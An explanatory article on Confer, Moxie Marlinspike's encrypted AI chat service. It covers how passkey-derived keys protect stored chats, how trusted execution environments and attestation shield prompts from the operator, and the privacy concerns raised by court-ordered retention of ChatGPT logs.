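# Confer, Moxie Marlinspike's private AI assistant

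## What Confer is and why Marlinspike built it

Confer is an AI chat service that looks and works much like ChatGPT or Claude, but it is designed to prevent its operator from reading users' messages or the model's replies. Moxie Marlinspike, the engineer who created the messaging app Signal, designed Confer and runs it with his company. Stored chats are encrypted with keys derived from each user's passkey, a login credential that replaces a password. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the server that the hardware isolates even from the machine's owner.

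Marlinspike, whose name is a pseudonym, co-founded the nonprofit behind Signal and was the first chief executive of the company that runs the app, until January 2022. He and Trevor Perrin designed the app's encryption protocol. According to Conversations with Tyler's *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance*, the same protocol secures WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Skype. In April 2016 Marlinspike, posting as moxie0 (2016), reported in *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* that after a year of work the protocol was in every version of WhatsApp, including those for old Nokia phones, and reached more than a billion monthly users. Users only had to update the app, whereas earlier tools such as PGP, a program for encrypting email, required people to manage their own keys, which most never bothered to do.

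Marlinspike tried Confer out with friends, then announced it in December 2025 in a blog post called "Confessions to a data lake". Users of the forum Hacker News were discussing the post by 24 December. Two technical posts explain how Confer works: "Passkey encryption", also from December, and "Private inference", from January 2026. Most press coverage appeared in January, which is probably why some reports date the launch to that month. *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* (Goodin, 2026), published on 13 January, still described Marlinspike as trialing the service.

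### Why an ordinary chatbot's operator can read everything

Encryption turns readable data, called plaintext, into ciphertext, which looks like noise to anyone without the right key. A key is a long secret number. A 32-byte key has 2^256 possible values, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, which is too many for anyone to try.

In the simplest encryption schemes, the same key locks and unlocks a message, so two strangers first need a safe way to share the key. A key pair avoids this problem by using two mathematically linked numbers, a public key that the owner gives to anyone and a private key that the owner keeps. Others can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt. The owner can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length,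 called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, so two people can check whether they have the same software by comparing hashes.

When someone sends a prompt to an ordinary chatbot, the browser and the company's server use the server's key pair to agree on a temporary key, and the browser encrypts the prompt with it. This is HTTPS, shown by the padlock in the browser's address bar. Someone listening in on a café's Wi-Fi gets only ciphertext. But the server also has the temporary key, so it decrypts the prompt and passes the plaintext to the model for inference, the step in which a trained model runs on a prompt and produces a response. The server then usually saves both the prompt and the response. The company may encrypt its database, but it holds those keys too. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) write in *Mind the Trust Gap* that messages to language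 models sit in the cloud as plain text, open to inspection or storage. A promise not to train on the chats doesn't change this. As heise online's *Confer* points out, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta can still read the chats if they need to.

End-to-end encryption keeps the keys at the endpoints of a conversation, so that no company in between can read it. On Signal, the sender's phone encrypts a message and the recipient's phone decrypts it, and the servers carry only ciphertext they cannot decrypt. This is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the recipient is the company's own computer. In the Hacker News thread *Confessions to a Data Lake* (2025), one commenter asked whether end-to-end encryption with a chatbot is any different from HTTPS. The answer depends on where the endpoint is. ChatGPT's endpoint is the company, while Confer's is meant to be a sealed compartment inside the server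 that the company cannot access. In a January 2026 Hacker News discussion, copied on the site frontpage, one commenter objected to calling this end-to-end encryption, because a break of the sealed hardware would expose users' data, and no server failure should be able to do that in a true end-to-end system.

### Confession and the honest interface

In "Confessions to a data lake", Marlinspike suggests that language models are "the first technology where the medium actively invites confession". He contrasts them with search engines, which taught people to be terse by taking keywords and returning links. Chatbots answer in sentences and ask follow-up questions, and people respond as they would to a confidant or a diary.

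"First" is too strong. A commenter on Hacker News replied with a one-line question about ELIZA, the program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, mainly by turning people's statements back into questions, and people confided in it. This costs Marlinspike a superlative but otherwise helps him. If a handful of pattern-matching rules could draw people out, then the conversational form is doing much of the work, and a system that can actually follow what the user is talking about should draw out more. (Other commenters argued over whether a language model is a "medium" at all in the sense of the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. Nothing in the case for privacy hangs on that.)

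Direct evidence that people say more when they feel unobserved is more limited. Marlinspike told Goodin that some Confer users had had "life-changing conversations", partly because they could include information they had not felt free to share with ChatGPT. But these users had sought out a privacy product, and their accounts come through the man who built it. The accounts also slightly weaken his argument, because people who held back on ChatGPT had noticed that the chat was not private despite its friendly interface.

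He also claims that people disclose more than facts. Gizmodo's *Signal's Founder Turns His Attention to AI's Privacy Problem* summarizes this as sharing "thinking patterns and uncertainties". This seems right, at least for long conversations. Someone who spends an evening asking an assistant whether to quit a job leaves a record of what they feared and which argument persuaded them, while their search history would show only that they looked up notice periods. The post doesn't measure how much such a record is worth to anyone, though, and plenty of chatbot use is no more revealing than search.

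The "data lake" in the title is an engineers' term for a huge store of raw data that a company keeps for later analysis. A Hacker News commenter joked that a company can pour tons of data into one and get barely anything out. With free text, that difficulty used to accidentally protect users, because somebody had to read it. Language models can now read it cheaply, so Marlinspike describes the place where chats end up as a lake "specifically designed for extracting meaning and context".

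Marlinspike argues that an interface should accurately represent how the technology beneath it works. Signal looks like a private one-to-one conversation because it is one. ChatGPT and Claude look like that too, but the companies behind them can read the conversations and sometimes train on them.

This principle of honesty does not by itself justify building Confer. A company could satisfy it with a banner above every chat warning that staff, contractors and courts may read what follows. Marlinspike's case for encryption also needs the premise that people should have somewhere to think in private. He supplies it when he says he wants a service for exploring ideas "without your own thoughts potentially conspiring against you someday". A reader who does not much value that privacy could accept the rest of his argument and ask only for the banner.

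### Who else is in the chat

Marlinspike argues that an honest interface would show a chat with an assistant as a group chat, whose other members are the company's staff, its business partners, hackers, future advertisers, and lawyers and governments with subpoenas. A year later, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that users feel they are talking with a friend when in fact "it's a huge group chat with many, many more people" (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*).

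Goodin notes that humans may read chats with Google's Gemini, and that opting out of storage or training usually still allows selective human review and enforcement of the terms of service. Constantin mentions a September 2026 report by The Next Web that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* quotes a company representative, who told the newspaper in December 2025 that OpenAI shares minimal data with third-party service providers. The concern about hackers is based on experience elsewhere, since large breaches of stored data happen regularly and chat logs are stored data.

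The courts are the best-documented members, because of a copyright suit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023. In May 2025 the Times and other news organizations asked for an order to preserve evidence, and within days Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output logs indefinitely. That included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans as covered by the order, along with most customers of the API, the interface through which other software calls the model. The order excluded the Enterprise and Edu plans, as well as API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, for whom OpenAI had nothing stored.

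OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and Wang formalized this in an order on 9 October. According to Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, logs that OpenAI had already saved remained accessible, and it still had to keep data from accounts that the Times had flagged. In late October, OpenAI still held some user data from April to September, stored securely with access for a small legal and security team.

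On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations. The Times had first demanded 1.4 billion, by OpenAI's account. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the 20 million were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. All of them took place before the preservation order, so most were presumably in OpenAI's ordinary storage because users had not deleted them.

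OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost at each step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that in December Wang held that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, since it would strip identifying details from the logs and a protective order limited their use. OpenAI had offered to search the logs and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs. Wang refused that offer, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI complied. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more output logs. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had been willing to produce five million of its users'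 conversations in another case, and Wang relied in part on that in ruling against OpenAI.

The group chat image is partly accurate. Outsiders did obtain users' conversations without having any interest in those users individually, even though the company objected and had strong commercial reasons to refuse. But nobody was reading the chats live, and most will never have a human reader besides their author. They are more like an archive that many people may later open. The safeguards also offer some protection, although removing names works less well on conversations than on most records, because a person who describes their job, town and illness may be recognizable without a name.

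The companies could also store less. Customers with zero data retention avoided the order without any special encryption. But for everyone else, deletion was company policy, and a judge suspended it in a few days. An operator that holds only ciphertext and no key has much less to hand over.

### Advertising

Marlinspike predicted that advertisers would enter AI chats and exploit what people reveal there. By mid-January 2026, weeks after his post, OpenAI was already testing advertising, as the TechCrunch article *Moxie Marlinspike has a privacy-conscious alternative to ChatGPT* noted.

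A test of ads is still some distance from what Marlinspike fears. Advertisers on Google and Facebook normally never see personal data, because the platform matches ads to users itself and sells the placement. So an advertiser would not be able to read a user's conversations as a lawyer with a subpoena can. The remaining worry is that the operator would profit from knowing what a user is anxious about, and would profit more if the assistant's answers favored a sponsor. He wants Confer to break "the feedback loop of your thoughts becoming targeted ads becoming thoughts".

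Encryption breaks only part of that loop. It stops the operator from building a profile out of stored chats. It would not stop a model that someone had instructed to push a product, because during inference the model has the whole conversation in front of it, hesitations included, and needs no profile. Protection against that has to come from elsewhere, such as software that outsiders can inspect and income that does not depend on ads. Confer has a paid version alongside the free one, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *What if your chatbot was end-to-end encrypted?*

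### Could users simply adjust?

People once wrote emails as if they were private. After learning that employers and providers could read them, more careful people stopped putting certain things in writing. Perhaps chatbot users will learn the same lesson, and the mismatch that bothers Marlinspike will fade without new technology.

Marlinspike could reasonably reply that users who adjust by holding back get worse help in the uses where an assistant is most valuable, because it knows less about their problem. A chatbot, unlike an email program, might also ask how its user has been sleeping, and it is harder to stay cautious when the chatbot keeps inviting the user to say more.

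The preservation order also showed that users could know OpenAI's stated policy and still be wrong about what would happen to their chats. Someone who deleted a chat in June 2025 might have known that OpenAI erased deleted chats within 30 days, but OpenAI kept the chat because a court had ordered it to. The Ars Technica article *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that when OpenAI complained that the order broke faith with its users, Stein suggested that the user agreement had always provided for retention in legal proceedings. To expect this, a user would have had to read the agreement and conclude that OpenAI might keep deleted chats.

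## How passkeys encrypt stored conversations

In "Passkey encryption", Marlinspike observes that cryptography turns the problem of securing data into the problem of managing keys. Confer can easily store a user's chats on its servers as ciphertext, but it is harder to decide where to keep the key, since the operator must never have it and the user expects to open the same chats on a phone and a laptop.

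### Why browsers made this hard

A phone app such as Signal can put its key in storage that the operating system guards. A website has no equally secure storage, so its code must keep any key it generates in one of the browser's general-purpose stores. *Encryption with pseudo random function (PRF)*, from What PWA Can Do Today, points out that someone who hacks the device can steal a key kept there. Clearing the browser's data also deletes the key, and browsers on other devices don't have it.

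Some services hand the key to the user instead. Cryptocurrency wallets show a seed phrase, usually 12 or 24 random words that encode the key, and ask the owner to write it down, but the owner can lose the paper. Other services compute the key from a password, but people choose passwords they can remember, and anyone with the ciphertext can try billions of guesses without the user noticing. Some apps keep the key on one device, so reinstalling the app wipes the history. This works poorly for an assistant if people want to reopen old conversations from any computer.

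Marlinspike wanted encrypted chat with a login that feels like an ordinary website's. Passkeys already offered that kind of login, and browsers were adding a way to get an encryption key from them.

### What a passkey does

A passkey is a key pair used to log in to one website. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), usually called WebAuthn, is the standard that describes how it works. When someone registers, the website asks their device for a new passkey. The user approves with a face scan, fingerprint or PIN. The device or password manager creates the key pair, keeps the private key and gives the website the public key. At each later login, the website sends a new random number, called a challenge. The user approves again, the device signs the challenge with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key.

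A thief who copies the website's database gets only public keys, which cannot log anyone in. The website never receives fingerprint or face data, because the device checks those itself. A browser will use a passkey only on the site it belongs to, so even a convincing fake site at another address cannot get the browser to use it.

Most passkeys sync to the owner's other devices through Apple's iCloud Keychain, Google Password Manager or a separate password manager such as 1Password. Passkeys on a hardware security key, such as a YubiKey, stay on that key.

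### From a passkey to a root key

Signing a challenge proves who is logging in but doesn't encrypt anything. The PRF (pseudo-random function) extension lets a passkey be used for encryption too. The website supplies an input called a salt, which need not be secret, and gets back 32 bytes. The same passkey and salt always produce the same bytes, which nobody can predict without the passkey. Valsorda's *Encrypting Files with Passkeys and age* compares this to a keyed hash, whose output depends on a secret as well as the input.

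Marlinspike's post describes the 32 bytes as coming from the passkey's private key. The standards use a different secret. Under the protocol that the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, publishes for authenticators, the device generates two random 32-byte values alongside each new passkey. It uses one when the user has passed a face, fingerprint or PIN check and the other when there was no check. WebAuthn's PRF extension always uses the value that requires the check. The browser first hashes the website's salt together with the text "WebAuthn PRF" and a zero byte, so that a website cannot obtain values meant for other software, such as the computer's own login. The device then applies HMAC-SHA-256, a standard keyed hash:

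`output = HMAC-SHA-256(secret, SHA-256("WebAuthn PRF" ‖ 0x00 ‖ salt))`

The symbol ‖ means "joined to". Passkey providers may build the function differently, but W3C tells them to pick it at random and not to use it for anything else.

Marlinspike's simplification does not weaken Confer, because the extra secret stays with the passkey, as the private key does. But the distinction between the two helps explain a failure that puzzled some early users. A password manager can store the private key and log people in to websites without supporting the extra secret.

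Confer treats the 32 bytes as a root key and derives from it the keys that encrypt chats. Yubico's *A Developer’s Guide to Deriving Keys with WebAuthn PRF and YubiKeys* recommends this step. A standard function called HKDF takes the root key and a label such as "chat encryption" and returns a subkey for that purpose. A different label gives an unrelated subkey, so a leaked subkey does not expose the others.

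The technique is older than Confer. Langley (2020), in *Intent to Ship*, proposed adding PRF to Chrome and gave encrypting user data as its purpose. The password managers Bitwarden and Dashlane have used it to unlock their vaults, and Valsorda built a tool that encrypts files with it. Marlinspike applied it to AI chat history.

### One passkey on two devices

Suppose someone signs up for Confer on an iPhone. iCloud Keychain creates a passkey that includes the PRF secret. Confer's web page supplies its salt, the user authenticates with Face ID, and the page receives the root key. The page then derives a chat key, encrypts the conversation and uploads the ciphertext.

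That evening the user opens Confer on a MacBook, where iCloud Keychain has already synced the passkey. The page supplies the same salt and the passkey has the same secret, so the same formula produces the same root key on the laptop, and the phone does not have to send it. The page downloads the ciphertext and decrypts it. Confer's server has the passkey's public key and the encrypted chats, but it cannot compute the root key from either.

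With a different salt, the laptop would get 32 unrelated bytes and could not decrypt the chats. The same would happen with a new passkey, even on the same account and laptop, because each passkey has its own secret. An app can still let several passkeys decrypt the same history. Yubico suggests encrypting the data with a single random key, then storing a separate copy of that key encrypted under each passkey.

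Goodin reprinted the few lines of code that Confer uses to request the root key. In this code, the browser generates the challenge itself, whereas in a WebAuthn login the server supplies it. This suggests that Confer makes the request to get the PRF output and doesn't use the signature. Accounts seem to have a separate login. Early users reported in *Confer: end-to-end encryption for AI chats*, a Privacy Guides forum thread, that Confer first required a Google account and later also accepted an email address. The operator could therefore probably link an account to an email address, although Goodin wrote that there was no way to do this.

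Goodin's report also makes two errors about the cryptography when it says that passkeys generate a "32-byte encryption keypair". A passkey's key pair is for signing, not encryption, and the 32 bytes are a single derived secret. Confer encrypts chats with keys derived from that secret.

The other mistake concerns forward secrecy, which means that stealing a long-term key does not expose past traffic. Goodin says stored chats have it because the key can change regularly. In his posts, Marlinspike claims it only for the encrypted connection to the model. Stored chats could hardly have it, because the user must still be able to open last year's conversations, and a thief with both the ciphertext and the root key could open them too.

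PRF allows an app to change keys. A website can submit an old and a new salt in one login, decrypt everything with the old key and encrypt it again with the new one. This helps if a thief has an old key but no old copy of the data, though not if the thief has the passkey itself, which will produce the right key for any salt.

Valsorda's tool uses a new salt for every file, so nobody can compute one value in advance and later use it to open them all. Confer's root key is a single value that opens the whole history. This is more convenient, because users authenticate once instead of for every chat. That choice seems right for an app that is supposed to feel like an ordinary website, but malicious software that extracts the root key from the browser once can read every chat the key protects.

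### Devices and password managers

PRF works only if the browser, the operating system and the software that stores the passkey all support it. In January 2026, according to Goodin, Confer worked without extra software on recent versions of macOS, iOS and Android. Windows users had to install a third-party authenticator, and Linux users needed a browser extension.

Windows has mostly caught up. *Passkeys & WebAuthn PRF for End-to-End Encryption (2026)* (Delitz, 2025), last updated in September 2026, tracks support for PRF. Microsoft added it to Windows Hello, the built-in login system, in a February 2026 update to Windows 11. It works fully with Firefox 148, Chrome 147, Edge 147 and later versions. Windows 10 still lacks it. Apple's early support, in iOS 18.0 to 18.3, had bugs that could cause data loss when someone used a passkey on their iPhone to log in on another device.

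Password managers are less predictable. In *Encryption key support for Confer.to / supporting PRF Encryption with Passkey storage*, a thread on Bitwarden's forum, a user reported that Bitwarden saved the Confer passkey on Windows 11 without PRF, so Confer showed an error. A YubiKey worked on the same machine. Bitwarden's support was still incomplete in August 2026, when Delitz found that it returned no PRF output in Chrome on a Mac. In a small number of results that visitors submitted to his test page, Bitwarden succeeded in all attempts with Firefox on Linux, 29% of attempts on Android and none in Safari on iPhones. In his own tests, Dashlane and NordPass returned no PRF output, while 1Password, Proton Pass, Enpass and Keeper worked.

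Bitwarden and Dashlane can use PRF for their own vaults without providing it to other websites, so a password manager that announces it "supports PRF" may still not provide it to Confer. Delitz advises developers against making a core feature depend on something that a third of their users may lack, as Confer more or less did.

The people this excluded were often privacy enthusiasts. One person on the Privacy Guides forum, who used a Mac with Firefox and Bitwarden and deliberately avoided iCloud, could not find a way to sign in. Another noted that on GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, only one browser supported PRF unless the user installed Google's services. Someone who had accepted Apple's or Google's defaults would have had no trouble. That is awkward for a privacy product, but it fits Marlinspike's aim of reaching people who do not want to think about keys.

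### Losing the passkey

Tim Cappalli, an editor of the WebAuthn standard, argues in *Please, please, please stop using passkeys for encrypting user data* that nobody should use passkeys this way. He imagines a user, Erika, who encrypts her message backups with a passkey and months later deletes it because she doesn't recognize it. When she gets a new phone a year after that, she recovers her account by phone number but finds that her messages and photos are gone for good. The deletion screens in Apple's, Google's and Bitwarden's password managers show no warning that deleting a passkey can destroy data. Willison (2026), who linked to the post, agreed that users "lose their passkeys all the time". Because of such dangers, the developers of SimpleWebAuthn, a library that helps websites add passkeys, refuse to make PRF easier to use.

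Part of this objection applies to any service whose operator has no key. If Confer could restore a lost history by itself, it could also read that history. But passkeys add a risk of their own, because the ease of use that Marlinspike wanted makes it less obvious that losing a passkey can mean losing the history. People know that a seed phrase is important because the app makes them write it down, but a passkey looks like a login, which they expect to be able to reset.

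Cappalli asks password managers to warn users before they delete a passkey that has PRF, and asks websites to explain up front what the passkey protects. A spare key would help more, and one user later reported that Confer had begun to let people sign up and log in with a recovery code instead of setting up a passkey right away. The code brings back some of the burden of a seed phrase, but it is optional. Many people also have less at stake than Erika, since they would miss old chats with an assistant less than family photos.

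### The company that syncs the passkey

A user whose passkey exists only in an Apple, Google or Microsoft account depends on that company to keep the account open. *Yep, Passkeys Still Have Problems* (2025) warns that these companies' passkey managers are hard to back up and that users can be locked out permanently. It recommends a manager that allows backups, such as Bitwarden, though Confer users have had a lot of trouble with Bitwarden.

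Syncing also gives attackers another target. According to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Google protects all of an account's synced passkeys with one master secret and requires a PIN before a new device can use them. eSecurity Planet's *New Google Password Manager Attacks Can Hijack Synced Passkeys* reports that Unit 42 also found that malware on a user's computer could obtain that secret.

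To decrypt stored chats, an attacker needs both the ciphertext, which Confer holds, and the passkey, which Apple or Google stores in encrypted form. A subpoena to either company alone would not produce a readable conversation. This separation does not protect against malware on the user's own computer, but such malware could read the chats off the screen however they were encrypted.

### Code that the operator delivers

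The PRF secret stays with the passkey, but the browser gives the root key to the code on Confer's web page. Confer's server sends that code each time someone opens the site. W3C warns developers that the standard way of packaging a login response for a server includes the PRF output unless they remove it, so a careless developer could upload users' keys by accident. A dishonest operator, or one under a secret court order, could do it deliberately by sending altered code to one person, who would probably never notice.

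Confer publishes its code, so outsiders can look for mistakes, but an ordinary browser does not check that the page it received matches the code they inspected. *Browser End-to-End Encryption* (2018) suggests that web apps address this problem by letting people download the whole app as a single page, so they have to trust the operator only once. That would not work easily for Confer, because a browser won't use Confer's passkey on a page opened from the user's disk. An installed app could get around this restriction, as the FIDO Alliance notes that Apple and Android let apps claim a website's domain for passkeys. An app store also normally gives everyone the same version, which makes it harder to target one person.

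In a browser, the security of stored chats depends on the operator not sending code that steals users' keys. The encryption still offers a good deal of protection, because the operator would have to attack its own users to read their chats, and would get keys only from people who logged in after the attack began.

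## Running the model on a server its operator cannot read

A server can store chats in encrypted form, but it normally needs data unencrypted to search it or run AI on it, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. Few people own a computer that can run a large model, so a company's server usually has to process their prompts as plaintext.

Marlinspike writes in "Private inference" that Confer decrypts prompts only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) that its own staff cannot look into. Before sending a prompt, the user's browser checks that the TEE is real and is running software Confer has published.

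### A sealed machine

Whoever administers an ordinary server can read everything in its memory. Cloud companies divide their servers into virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical computer. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can read each one's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so a hypervisor that copies the memory gets ciphertext. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

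Large models run mostly on graphics chips (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for private inference, explains how this works on Nvidia's H100. The processor and the GPU set up an encrypted session, and data stays encrypted as it travels between them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

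Isolation only helps distant users if they can verify that the isolated machine exists and what software it is running. Remote attestation lets them do this. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software being loaded to produce a measurement. It then signs a statement, called a quote, that contains the measurement and a few bytes chosen by the software inside. Anyone can check the signature against the chip maker's certificates.

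### One prompt from browser to model

Suppose a Confer user wants advice about reporting their manager. The browser first starts a Noise handshake with the TEE. Noise is a framework for encrypted connections created by Perrin, Marlinspike's collaborator on Signal. The browser picks a secret number *a* and the TEE picks a secret number *b*. Each multiplies a publicly known point *G* on an elliptic curve by its own number and sends the result. Each then multiplies what it received by its own number, and they arrive at the same value:

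`a · (b · G) = b · (a · G)`

Someone who records both messages sees *a · G* and *b · G* but cannot feasibly compute the shared value. The browser now shares a secret with another party but hasn't yet verified who that party is. The TEE therefore sends a quote with its part of the handshake, and the browser checks the quote before sending the prompt.

The browser starts with the chip maker's signature. Without that check, Confer could use an ordinary server and make up a quote.

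Next, the browser checks that the public key in the quote matches the key used in the handshake. Without this check, an operator could keep one properly configured TEE, obtain a genuine quote from it, and show that quote to users whose connections end at an ordinary server. The check prevents this because the ordinary server lacks the matching private key, so it cannot complete a handshake that uses the public key in the quote.

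Finally, the browser looks for the measurement in the transparency log, a public, append-only record of Confer's software releases. This rules out the possibility that a genuine TEE is running altered software. It also prevents Confer from secretly giving one person a different version, because browsers accept only releases that everyone can see.

If everything matches, the browser and the TEE derive temporary session keys from their shared secret. The browser encrypts the prompt with these keys, and the TEE decrypts it, runs the model, and encrypts the reply. Other servers along the route carry only ciphertext. Both sides then discard the session keys, which gives the connection the forward secrecy that stored chats lack.

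All of these checks run in the web page's code, so they share the weakness of the stored chats: Confer's server delivers that code.

### How one hash covers a whole disk

The measurement covers what the machine loads at startup, including the kernel (the core of the operating system) and its command line, a short string of settings. The programs that handle prompts are on the disk. A Linux feature called dm-verity extends the measurement to them, according to the README in openinertia's *Confer Image*, a copy of the published code for Confer's virtual machine.

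Dm-verity typically divides a disk into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each one. A hash takes up 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit into a block, which dm-verity then hashes. An 8-gigabyte disk has about two million blocks. Their hashes fill 16,384 blocks, the hashes of those fill 128, and the hashes of those fill one. The hash of that last block is the root hash. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the kernel check any block as it reads it by computing four hashes, instead of hashing the whole disk.

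Confer puts the root hash in the kernel command line, which the hardware measures. If someone at Confer wanted to record prompts, they might change one byte in the program that handles them, switching a logging option from 0 to 1. That would change the hash of the block containing that byte and every hash above it, up to the root.

Someone who altered a disk block could leave the old root hash in the command line. The measurement would still be correct, but the kernel would find that the block doesn't match its hash and would not read it. Replacing the root hash would let the machine run, but it would change the measurement. Browsers would not find a matching release in the log, so they would not send prompts. Removing the check from the kernel would also change the measurement, because the hardware measures the kernel too. The only remaining option would be to publish the altered version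 as an official release. Browsers would accept it, but there would be public evidence of the change.

That evidence is useful only if outsiders can connect a measurement to source code they can read. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source and get identical files, and therefore the same measurement. Timestamps, randomness, undeclared inputs and differences between compilers prevent this in ordinary builds, according to a 2024 talk at the software conference FOSDEM. Confer builds its image with Nix and mkosi, two of the tools the talk recommended. Apple publishes the software images for its comparable service, Private Cloud Compute, but *OpenPcc* notes that outsiders cannot rebuild them from source.

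### One machine for many users

Confer's users can share one copy of the model, according to a reply in the thread *I don't understand how Moxie Marlinspike's Confer "Private LLM" works*. A language model keeps no memory between messages, so each new prompt is sent with the conversation so far. The model can answer one person, then the next, and each person has separate session keys. The reader who started the thread had assumed that every user would need a separate virtual machine with its own copy of the model, which would be prohibitively expensive.

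The software inside the TEE must therefore keep users' data separate. While a model works, it stores intermediate results in a KV cache, and *OpenPcc* cites research in which people reconstructed prompts from such caches. Its design wipes the cache before a response leaves the machine. If a service did this carelessly, one customer might learn something about another's conversation even though the operator saw nothing.

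### The processor and the model's weights

The README lists Nvidia drivers, the inference program vLLM and a Java program that passes messages to vLLM, but it doesn't name the processor. People who discussed Confer online mostly assumed it was made by Intel, and one mentioned Nvidia's H100.

The README doesn't mention the model's weights either, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. In January 2026, a Hacker News commenter who had looked at the code reported that the weights seemed to come from a separate disk without dm-verity. If so, the measurement doesn't cover them. This probably doesn't expose anyone's chats, since weights are normally just numbers and can't send data. But Confer could replace the model with one trained to favor a sponsor, and every check in the browser would still pass. Confer should close this gap, since its founder worries about manipulative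 advertising.

Other developers have closed this gap. Tinfoil, a rival private AI service, also loads weights after startup, but it publishes a dm-verity root hash for them and rejects any disk that doesn't match, according to its *Attestation Architecture*. The research system in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) includes hashes of the model files in its measured software and checks the files against them before loading the model. Confer could do the same, and may have done so since January.

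### Is this end-to-end encryption?

Confer's defenders argue that when someone writes to an AI model, the model is the intended recipient, and the trusted execution environment (TEE) is where it receives messages. On this view, the TEE is one of the ends in end-to-end encryption, as a friend's phone would be.

Critics think of an end as a device that belongs to a participant in the conversation. Some commenters required the user to control both ends, but that would rule out Signal, whose users don't control their friends' phones. A stronger objection is that Confer runs or rents the server that its TEE is on, whereas the company that Signal's encryption is supposed to keep out doesn't control a friend's phone. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* adds that people treat AI assistants as personal tools although corporations own them and control access to the data.

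Confer fits the usual definition of end-to-end encryption, but because of Signal, people expect protection even if someone breaks into the company, and Confer can't promise that for the TEE. According to Constantin, Marlinspike told Cowen in October 2026 that only users can read their Confer chats and that he cannot. That claim is clearer than "end-to-end encrypted", but it is true only while the hardware remains secure.

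The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, is skeptical about TEEs in messaging apps. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) contrasts TEEs with end-to-end encryption, which helps provide "mathematical guarantees" that a messaging company cannot read messages. Portnoy and Klosowski are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the user's device. EFF also says app makers must not weaken the security of encrypted chats when they add AI.

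Using a TEE can weaken privacy in a messaging app but improve it in a chatbot such as Confer. If WhatsApp sends a private message to a TEE to be summarized, the message's privacy no longer depends on encryption alone but also on the hardware. Prompts to an ordinary chatbot have no protection from its operator, so a TEE can add some.

### What the user still has to trust

Attestation identifies software but doesn't show that it is harmless. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, demonstrated this with a small model of Apple's system. They wrote two programs that processed photographs and put the measurements of both in an approved log. One also secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data per photograph. Both programs passed the same checks on 27 photographs and returned identical images. Yet the researchers could almost perfectly reconstruct the small version of the picture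 that the program had analyzed from the data it secretly kept.

Marlinspike answers that Confer's code is public, so outsiders can look for anything like this. How much that helps depends on how much code there is. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) describes a TEE relay for AI requests whose trusted path has only 851 lines. In a test with ten planted violations of the relay's security rules, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. Confer's image contains an Ubuntu operating system, GPU drivers and a full inference program. Nobody can read all of that as thoroughly, though reviewers can concentrate on the much smaller part that Confer's developers wrote.

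Users also have to trust the chip makers. If a maker's signing key leaked, or a government forced the company to sign a false quote, an ordinary server could pass for a TEE. Confer uses other companies' chips, so the company that runs the service is separate from the companies that vouch for the hardware. *OpenPcc* criticizes the original Private Cloud Compute for lacking this separation, because Apple designed the chips, certified them and ran the service. But more suppliers also mean more places for something to go wrong, as Husain and Nguyen point out about Apple's June 2026 decision to extend its service to Intel and Nvidia hardware in Google's data centers. A serious flaw in either the processor or the GPU could be enough to expose prompts.

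TEE designers concentrate on software attacks and do not promise protection against everyone who has physical access to the machine, specialized equipment and enough time. This limit matters because the operator, or the data center it rents from, has that access. Still, a physical attack takes much more effort than a database query, so a legal department could not get chats simply by asking an employee to look them up. Forward secrecy protects earlier connections, and stored chats remain encrypted under the user's root key. But if a user continues an old conversation during an attack, the browser has to send the earlier messages to the TEE again, which exposes them to the attack.

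Even a perfect TEE leaves metadata visible. Xie and colleagues list what their relay's operator can still see, including the length of each request and response, the timing, and the pace at which the answer streams back. A chat service also normally sees the user's internet address. This metadata doesn't include the words of a conversation, but it can still reveal something about the user, such as a week of long exchanges at four in the morning. Apple sends requests through an outside relay that hides users' addresses from its servers. Confer's users can get a similar effect with Tor or a VPN, although they still have to log in to an account.

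### The audit of WhatsApp's system

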